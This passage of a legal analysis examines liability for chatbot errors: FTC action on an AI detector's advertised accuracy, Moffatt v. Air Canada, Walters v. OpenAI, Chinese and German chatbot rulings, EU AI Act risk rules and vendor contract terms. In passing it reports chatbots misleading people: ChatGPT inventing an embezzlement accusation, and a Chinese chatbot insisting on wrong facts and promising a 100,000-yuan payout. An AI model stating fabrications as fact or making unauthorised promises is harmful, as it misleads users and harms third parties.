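In a later case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did publish the evidence against an advertised figure. Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The FTC's *Complaint*, issued in August 2025, traces the number to a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, but never tested it on that kind of text.

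The students had tested it, and their results were public:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text, as Workado advertised it | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text that was not academic | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model detected | 53.2% |

When it announced the proposed settlement, the FTC said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is fair as a description of how well it detects AI-written copy, but it leaves out how often the product wrongly flags human writing. If the last two results come from the same test, with equal amounts of human and AI text, the model missed nearly half of the AI text but wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human text. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference either.

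The FTC charged that Workado's 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate support when it made the claim, so the FTC did not have to prove the claim was false. Under the second part of the charge, a company can be at fault for publishing a number that later turns out to be correct.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars it from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must keep its test data, its statistical analysis, its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected uses, and any results or complaints that cast doubt on its claims. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years and includes no fine.

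Pieces' settlement requires it to either explain its metric to customers or hire an auditor. Workado, under its own settlement, must hold good evidence but need not show it to customers. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined, reasoning that the ban on unsupported claims was enough.

### What a deployer takes on by publishing a rate

These settlements bind only the companies that signed them, but they are a good guide to what regulators expect. A deployer that publishes a failure rate should already have tested the product on the inputs its customers will use, and be able to state what it counted. It also can't safely rely on someone else's figure. Workado's came from the people who built the model, and Workado was still responsible for it. A hospital that repeats its vendor's error rate to patients could be responsible for that rate too.

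Workado's order requires the company to have timely evidence whenever it repeats a claim, so a test of last year's model may not support this year's advertisement. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, warn that Texas interprets its law as covering old or obscure statements, even if no consumer relied on them or suffered harm. Under that interpretation, an outdated accuracy figure still on a company's website is a legal risk.

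Neither settlement would stop a vendor from truthfully advertising that 5% of its summaries contain an error, and neither requires a company to publish a rate at all. One of the advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado display its tools' accuracy on its website, and the FTC refused. A cautious company therefore has some reason to publish nothing, which leaves its customers with less information than an imperfect figure would.

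Replacing the advertised rate with a general assurance may not be legally safer. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled people about how safe ChatGPT was, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

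## Air Canada and OpenAI in court: when a wrong answer creates liability

A company can be liable for a single wrong answer even if it has never advertised an error rate. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. But in 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI over an accusation that ChatGPT had made up. Both of these early cases involved negligence, or failure to take reasonable care.

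### The refund Air Canada's chatbot promised

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule, which allowed no claims after travel. Moffatt booked at full price and applied for the refund within a week. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

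The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, treats this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

| Element | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot contradicted the airline's own web page |
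| It made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Customers can't know which part of a website is accurate |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away, but it didn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its site against another.

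Air Canada's other two defences failed for lack of evidence. It relied on its contract terms without providing a copy of them, and it wanted to deduct a $200 coupon that Moffatt denied accepting.

The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. (The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, or $1,640.36 together, but the tribunal used a total of $1,630.36, so the award seems to be $10 too low.)

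The tribunal found Air Canada negligent with little evidence or analysis. The airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling doesn't establish whether it used a language model. Nobody presented an overall accuracy rate, and the tribunal didn't discuss how the airline had tested the chatbot or what a careful airline would have done. It considered only one answer and whether the airline had taken reasonable care over it. Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), a comment on a mailing list for legal scholars, calls the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes it as one of two signs that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were, for what chatbots tell customers on their websites.

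### The accusation ChatGPT made up

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, he pasted parts of the legal complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he then gave it a link to the document, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't read the link. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. The real lawsuit was about something else. Riehl, who was on the foundation's board, established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

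Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, on three grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim.

The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning, and the warnings mattered most here. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", and it had just told him that it couldn't open the document. Under OpenAI's terms, as quoted by the think tank AEI, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy". Cason concluded that a reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the accusation without checking it.

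This defence depends heavily on who the reader is. Some testers of GOV.UK Chat thought its answers couldn't be wrong, and a court might struggle to treat them like Riehl. The warning also went to Riehl, but the false statement was about Walters, who hadn't agreed to anything. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that warnings will keep their weight as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more.

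The second ground was fault. Walters had to show at least that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable publisher in its position. He offered no evidence of what procedures such a publisher would have used, or that OpenAI had failed to use them. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing this kind of error, and Walters didn't try to rebut this. Cason also counted the warnings in OpenAI's favour. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.

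Walters's lawyer argued that a "prudent man" would not have released a system that makes up false statements about people, the ABA Journal reported. Cason rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every mistaken output, no matter how much care it took. This part of the ruling is the most useful to deployers because it means releasing a product that is known to fail sometimes is not negligent in itself. But Cason did not decide what failure rate would be acceptable.

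The third ground was that Walters had suffered no loss, as he admitted under oath. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires before a court can award punitive damages.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the case so weak that it offers only limited lessons. The post also criticises using industry practice as a yardstick, because OpenAI is big enough to set the standard it then has to meet, while a smaller company may not be able to afford to meet it.

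Leading an industry doesn't prove that a company is careful enough, either. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company liable for not carrying radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tugs had none. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### The Hand formula

Fifteen years later, Hand proposed a test for which precautions a company owes to others. *United States v. Carroll Towing* concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

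B < P × L.

This assumes that the precaution prevents the accident altogether. Most checks on a language model catch only some errors, so it makes more sense to compare the cost of a check with the expected loss it prevents.

Suppose a company's chatbot gives 50,000 answers about refunds a month, 1% of them are wrong, and each wrong answer costs a customer $40. That makes 500 wrong answers and a loss of $20,000. A check that costs $8,000 a month and prevents half the loss saves customers $10,000, so the company owes it to them. The other rows vary the numbers:

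| Answers a month | Wrong | Monthly loss | Cost of the check | Loss prevented | Owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| 50,000, with that check in place | 0.5% | $10,000 | $8,000 for a second check | $5,000 | No |
| 5,000 | 1% | $2,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 | No |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | $2,000 | $500 | $1,000 | Yes |

A company with a 0.1% error rate can therefore be negligent for skipping a cheap check, even if another with a 0.5% rate has done everything the formula requires. The error rate matters only in combination with the number of answers, the harm from each error and the cost of the next precaution.

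Even a very rare failure can create a large expected loss if the harm is severe. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, observe that the worst AI incidents have gone from made-up refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. A health chatbot might also give 50,000 answers a month. If one answer in ten million led to a death, and a court valued the death at $10 million, the expected loss would be $50,000 a month, two and a half times that of the refund chatbot.

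### Problems with the formula

Courts seldom do this calculation. Neither Cason nor the Canadian tribunal did, and they probably couldn't have, since the parties rarely know how much loss each error causes or how many errors a given check would prevent. Judges more often ask what other companies in the industry do, whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and whether there was an obvious fix.

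The formula is still a good guide to errors that a company already knows about. If ten other customers a month had received Moffatt's answer and lost as much as he did, they would have lost about $6,500 a month in total, and correcting one answer should cost far less. The comparison would be the same even if the chatbot were 99.9% accurate overall.

A bigger difficulty is that the formula counts customers' losses equally with the company's, while the company counts only what it expects to pay. If one customer in 50 pursues the $40, the company expects to pay $400 a month and has no financial reason to buy the $8,000 check. The threat of being found negligent may not change that, because few people will sue over $40. Moffatt's tribunal fees alone were $125, though Air Canada had to reimburse them.

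Even if the company buys the check, customers still lose $10,000 a month to the remaining errors, and negligence law doesn't compensate them. One defence is that spending another $8,000 to prevent $5,000 in losses would raise prices by more than customers gained. That argument is reasonable when the same customers pay the prices and suffer the losses. It is much less convincing for someone like Walters, who had no part in the conversation that produced the false accusation.

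### Rulings since then

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a result much like Cason's around the start of 2026. A chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus, insisted that it was right, and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The student sued. According to Cai, in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, the court held that the chatbot's promise didn't bind the provider and that the student had shown no actual harm. It also held that a chatbot is a service, so the provider was liable only if it was at fault. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) adds that the provider had taken reasonable care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning its users. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final, according to Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG.

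Air Canada's chatbot also promised money, and the airline had to pay. But that chatbot was describing the airline's own refund policy, and Moffatt bought tickets because of the answer. The student received a made-up promise from a general-purpose chatbot and suffered no loss.

Two German courts ruled more strictly in May 2026. In Hamm, a consumer association sued Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its source material was correct, and that people know AI makes mistakes. The court held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct. It noted that Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint by giving the chatbot an instruction and filtering the German word for "specialist". The ruling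 was not final in June, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

In the other case, AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to subscription scams. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled that the summaries were Google's own statements, partly because they made connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google argued that users knew they had to check AI output against the links. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse the person who made it. The summaries read as complete answers and gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that they would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

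That conflicts with Cason's treatment of warnings, though the answer in the German case had no warning. The results are easier to reconcile because the claims were different. Walters and the Chinese student needed to show fault. The German claimants mainly wanted orders to stop the false statements, and LG München I held that such orders require no fault. The court suggested that a duty to check a summary might arise only after a complaint, but Google had received two and still hadn't compared the text with its sources.

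Under these orders, Google and Aesthetify each face fines of up to €250,000 per breach, although Aesthetify faces them only for breaches that are its fault. The acceptable failure rate for the statements the orders cover is therefore close to zero.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, adds rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg and sees German courts converging on the view that a company is responsible for what its AI tells the public. That conclusion may be premature, because Germany's highest civil court has not yet decided the question. In California, a 2025 law bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, according to DLA Piper.

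### Whether a low error rate is a defence

A low measured failure rate is not a defence by itself, and none of these five rulings depended on one. Google told reporters that it would appeal and that the "vast majority" of its summaries were accurate, according to the news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). That may well be true, but it is not an answer to a claim about a particular false statement.

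A low failure rate is more useful against a negligence claim, because it is evidence of care. OpenAI won partly because it could describe what it had done to reduce errors, while Air Canada gave no information about its chatbot. A deployer facing such a claim would want test results on the kind of question that went wrong, and a record of which further checks it considered and why it rejected them. The claimant could still win by identifying one cheap check the deployer missed or a complaint it ignored. Evidence of care may not help at all under laws that impose liability without fault, such as strict product liability.

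A low failure rate can even weaken the defence that worked for OpenAI. It is more reasonable to rely on a more accurate product, so a company that advertises 99% accuracy will struggle to persuade a judge that no sensible user would have believed its product's answers.

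## European Union law on declared accuracy and acceptable remaining risk

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), will soon require some AI companies to set their own limits on acceptable risk before testing and to declare how accurate their products are. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people injured by defective software claim compensation without proving negligence. Neither law sets a maximum failure rate.

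### Which language model products are high-risk

Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act, on risk and accuracy, apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess before sale. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses.

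A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate people automatically. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before launch.

Classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies, as the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains. The same language model could therefore power all of these products:

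| Product | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Airline chatbot that answers refund questions | No | Neither a listed use nor a regulated product |
| Tool that ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is a listed use, and ranking people is profiling |
| Tool that only puts CVs into a standard format | Probably not | A narrow procedural task |
| Tool that scores a person's creditworthiness | Yes | A listed use |
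| App that suggests a diagnosis or treatment | Usually | A medical device that an outside body normally has to assess |
| Chatbot that gives general health information | Usually not | Not a medical device unless its provider intends it for diagnosis or treatment |

Small print won't necessarily keep a product out of the category, because the intended purpose includes what the provider's advertising promises.

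In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A chatbot built into a hospital ventilator doesn't qualify if it is there only for convenience, but it does if a malfunction would endanger a patient. The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but in May it was still consulting on its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026).

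### Who judges the remaining risk

The "provider" makes the judgement. This is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on another company's model can therefore be both provider and deployer.

The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep reviewing them for as long as the system is in use. The risk that remains from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The article doesn't define "acceptable", but it does tell the provider how to get there:

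1. Eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Add controls, where appropriate, for risks that it can't eliminate.
3. Give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

The provider must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A team that chose its pass mark after seeing the results, as some product teams in the second section seem to have done, would break this rule. A provider could still choose a lenient threshold in advance, but would have to defend it as appropriate.

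Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must declare the system's accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page shows. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74*. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy.

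An independent body normally assesses a medical device, but among the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, only biometric systems may require this. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, assesses its own compliance. Authorities can investigate later and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

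The deployer doesn't have to repeat the provider's judgement about acceptable risk or retest the declared accuracy, but skipping testing altogether would be unwise.

A deployer can also become a provider without building anything, either by putting its own name on a high-risk system or by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a company that starts using a general office chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the duties in Articles 9 and 15.

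### Unfinished standards and later dates

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate procedures for individual hazards and for the overall risk, and makes management responsible for the policy behind the criteria. That should make it harder for a product team to relax its criteria after a bad test, but the provider still sets the numbers. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for the draft, gives March 2027 as the planned publication date.

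The accuracy standard seems to be further behind. Germany's standards body, DIN, opened its project for the standard only in August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The standard will contain requirements and guidance but won't be specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to set a minimum accuracy for uses such as medical advice.

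These delays are one reason why the European Union postponed the high-risk rules. In December 2026, Articles 9 and 15 do not yet bind anyone:

| Systems | Articles 9 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

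Other systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early, and perhaps to put off improvements. Replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change, though the amendment doesn't mention that case.

Medical devices may also get lighter duties under the Act. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 for those products.

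### Strict liability for defective software

The Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it now covers AI and other software, as Inside Privacy explains. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A company that sells software under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another company built it.

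A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, whether it can keep learning after release, and what its intended users need. If the product is meant to prevent harm, courts also consider whether it failed to do so. A product is not defective just because a better one exists.

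The Directive covers these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use professionally

It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the Air Canada customer who overpaid for his flights would have no claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that handle money, citing JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

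The injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. That would be very difficult for a patient suing a software company, so the Directive, among other measures, lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, with protection for trade secrets. Reed Smith adds that the court can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, and that many member states do not protect the advice of in-house lawyers from disclosure.

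A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The court must presume causation if the product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

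The company has a defence if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states can depart from this rule. Finland excludes the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it for most products.

Under the Directive, a company can't exclude or limit its liability to the injured person by contract, so the $200 cap in Doctronic's terms of service would not limit a claim under it.

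Member states have to put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken initial steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a company. National courts must apply the existing law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

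### A medical app that meets its declared accuracy

Suppose a company launches a symptom-assessment app in the EU in late 2028. The app recommends that patients call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home, and a clinic offers it to its patients. Each year 20,000 people use the app during a medical emergency. The company declares in the instructions that the app misses no more than 0.5% of emergencies, which would be at most 100 of those 20,000.

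In the first year it misses 80, or 0.4%. The true rate could be as high as about 0.48% by the confidence-bound method in the first section, so the app meets its declared level even after allowing for chance. One of the 80 is a woman whose heart attack the app mistakes for indigestion. She stays at home and suffers permanent heart damage.

The app is high-risk under the AI Act because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. The Act requires the company to set its threshold before testing and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Meeting the 0.5% threshold doesn't prove that the company complied with Article 9, which also requires it to reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible. If a simple rule about chest pain would have caught 30 of the 80 missed emergencies, the company may have broken the law despite meeting its threshold. The authorities could fine it,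 but the Act gives the patient no right to compensation.

The patient would have to claim under the Product Liability Directive, and the company might first argue that bad advice is not a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that inaccurate health advice did not make a newspaper defective. The newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive's recitals state that information is not a product. The patient could reply that the app did more than publish information, because it processed her symptoms and produced the wrong result. Her argument seems stronger, but no court has decided the point under the new rules.

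She and the company would then dispute how much safety she was entitled to expect. The company would cite its declared miss rate. She could answer that the declaration was in instructions written for the clinic, and that the app had failed at the one thing it was for. The declared rate is relevant evidence, but it isn't conclusive.

A 2015 Court of Justice ruling on pacemakers suggests that comparisons with similar apps would matter. The Court held that a pacemaker could be defective because its production series had an abnormally high risk of failure, even without proof that the individual device was faulty. The patient has a good argument if similar apps miss 0.1% of emergencies. If they miss 1%, a court could decide that this app was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and she would get nothing, because even strict liability requires a defect.

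Her chances would improve if she had typed textbook symptoms of a heart attack, because a court might treat the answer as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. The company's test results and its reasons for accepting 0.5% could also become evidence. The state-of-knowledge defence would probably not help the company much, since it knew the app missed some emergencies and had published the rate.

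If she wins, the company pays for losses such as treatment and lost earnings, and for pain and suffering where national law allows it. The supplier of the language model could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The clinic wouldn't normally be liable under the Directive, but it could face a negligence claim.

### Whether providers should decide what is acceptable

A single legal limit would be hard to write. A 1% error rate might be harmless in a tool that suggests revision questions, but it would mean 200 missed emergencies a year in the symptom app. A fixed number could also become outdated as models improve, and companies could meet it by defining errors more narrowly. The provider knows its product best, and EU medical device law already uses almost the same test of acceptable remaining risk.

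The obvious objection is that the provider earns money from the product while other people suffer from its mistakes. Medical device law also requires manufacturers to weigh risks against the benefits to patients, whereas Article 9 doesn't mention benefits. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written when the law was a draft, called the Commission's approach to acceptability unworkable. It supported amendments adding reasonableness, cost–benefit analysis, more stakeholder involvement and guidance from regulators. The final text partly addresses this criticism by limiting Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, but it still doesn't require the provider to consult the people its errors will affect.

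*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the final text partly through the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", which the NHS trust's risk procedure also uses. Suppose a second model would cost the symptom app's provider €2 million a year and catch ten more emergencies a year. Read literally, a requirement to reduce risk "as far as technically feasible" would make the provider add the second model whatever it cost. Under the proposed interpretation, the decision would depend on whether €200,000 per additional emergency caught is out of proportion to the harm, which it probably isn't for heart attacks.

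Leaving the judgement to the provider is easier to defend for the symptom app than for a tool that ranks job applicants. An outside body assesses the app, and the app's maker may have to compensate patients injured because of a careless threshold. The provider of the ranking tool assesses itself, and an applicant it wrongly rejects has usually lost only income, which the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. The applicant might have a discrimination claim under other laws.

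The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (October 2026) discussed the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

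## Model vendors' contracts: disclaimers, liability caps and indemnities

The large vendors' standard contracts offer very little to a deployer that loses money because a model gave wrong answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts leave the deployer to check the answers, disclaim any warranty that they are accurate, and limit most other claims to a year's fees.

### What the standard terms promise

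OpenAI's current business agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms. Like the May 2025 version it replaced, it caps liability at a year's fees. The table compares the May 2025 version with OpenAI's version for US federal agencies and with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to June 2025.

| | OpenAI, standard (May 2025) | OpenAI, federal (April 2026) | Anthropic (June 2025) |
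|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | Service will materially match its documentation | Same | None |
| Accuracy of answers | Disclaimed | Disclaimed | Disclaimed |
| Who must check answers | Customer | Customer | Customer, which must also warn its users |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event | Same | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities, fees owed | Same, plus fraud, and injury or death from negligence | Indemnities |
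| Vendor indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims | Same | Same |
| Customer indemnifies vendor for | Claims over its application, its inputs and outputs, or misuse | Nothing | Claims over its inputs or prohibited uses |

OpenAI's promise about documentation could help a deployer if, for example, the documentation specifies a data format and the model doesn't follow it. It is unlikely to help with a wrong answer about refunds, because OpenAI separately declines to guarantee that output will be accurate.

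Both companies also exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits. A deployer therefore can't normally recover the business it loses when customers leave after a run of bad answers, even if it proves that the vendor broke the contract.

Anthropic requires deployers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. That warning might help a deployer in court, as similar warnings helped OpenAI in Mark Walters's lawsuit. But it is awkward to give customers this warning if the product's main purpose is to answer their questions.

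The vendors' terms for specialist products are similar. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify its information and never rely on it primarily or solely when making decisions about a patient. The terms also make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, including purchases.

Google's terms change often. Google Cloud (2026) lists a revision of its main terms on 1 June, and ConductAtlas detected another in October that extended the ban on high-risk uses to AI agents. The main terms cap Google's liability, and in October 2025 Google Cloud updated that clause to include Workspace, its office software. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes a warning in an earlier version of the Workspace terms that the AI might produce inaccurate output.

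The indemnities can make a deployer liable for more than the cap. Suppose a deployer's chatbot falsely accuses someone of embezzlement, and that person sues OpenAI. OpenAI's May 2025 terms would require the deployer to cover OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, because the claim concerns the deployer's application. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the deployer's liability would be unlimited, while OpenAI would owe the deployer nothing, or at most a year's fees, for the same answer. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower because it covers claims related to the customer's inputs but not the outputs, though a lawyer could argue that every answer is related to an input.

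A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract, so it doesn't stop an injured outsider from suing the vendor. EU law also forbids manufacturers from limiting their liability toward people injured by defective products.

### How a copyright indemnity works

Vendors are much more generous about copyright. If a novelist claims that a deployer's chatbot reproduced passages from her book, the indemnity works roughly like this:

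1. The deployer promptly tells the vendor about the claim. Under Anthropic's terms, a delay that seriously harms the defence releases Anthropic from its promise.
2. The vendor checks that the deployer was using a covered service and that no exclusion applies.
3. The vendor takes over the defence and chooses the lawyers, and the deployer cooperates.
4. If the vendor wants to settle, the deployer can reject terms that would make it admit liability.
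5. The vendor pays the judgment or the settlement. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic applies its liability cap to this payment.

Most disputes will probably concern the second step. The main exclusions are similar across vendors. The source for Google's exclusions is the wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

| What can void the indemnity for output | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
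|---|---|---|---|
| Customer knew or should have known that the output infringed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer bypassed filters, citations or similar tools | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Customer changed the output or combined it with other products | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Customer had no right to use its own input or tuning data | Yes | Yes | Yes, for tuning data |
| Claim concerns a trademark used in trade | Yes | Yes | Yes |
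| Customer kept using the output after the rights holder complained | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude some claims where the customer has combined output with other products. Anthropic withdraws its cover only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the combination, so the cover should survive if the novelist would have had the same claim without the deployer's software. OpenAI's exclusion has no such qualifier and applies wherever the customer used the output "in combination with products or services not provided by" OpenAI. Nearly every deployer that builds its own product on OpenAI's models does that, so the exclusion, read literally, would remove most of the cover. A court might well read it more narrowly, but a deployer would be wise to have the wording changed before it signs.

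A deployer also has to check whether the vendor's indemnity covers the model it uses. Google Cloud says its platform offers more than 200 models from Google and its partners, but the model families on its list of indemnified services, such as Gemini and Imagen, are Google's own. A deployer that chooses a partner's model has to rely on other terms for protection. OpenAI excludes test versions from its indemnity, along with a feature that turns text into synthetic speech. Google clarified in May 2026 that a test component inside a finished service doesn't cancel its other commitments for that service.

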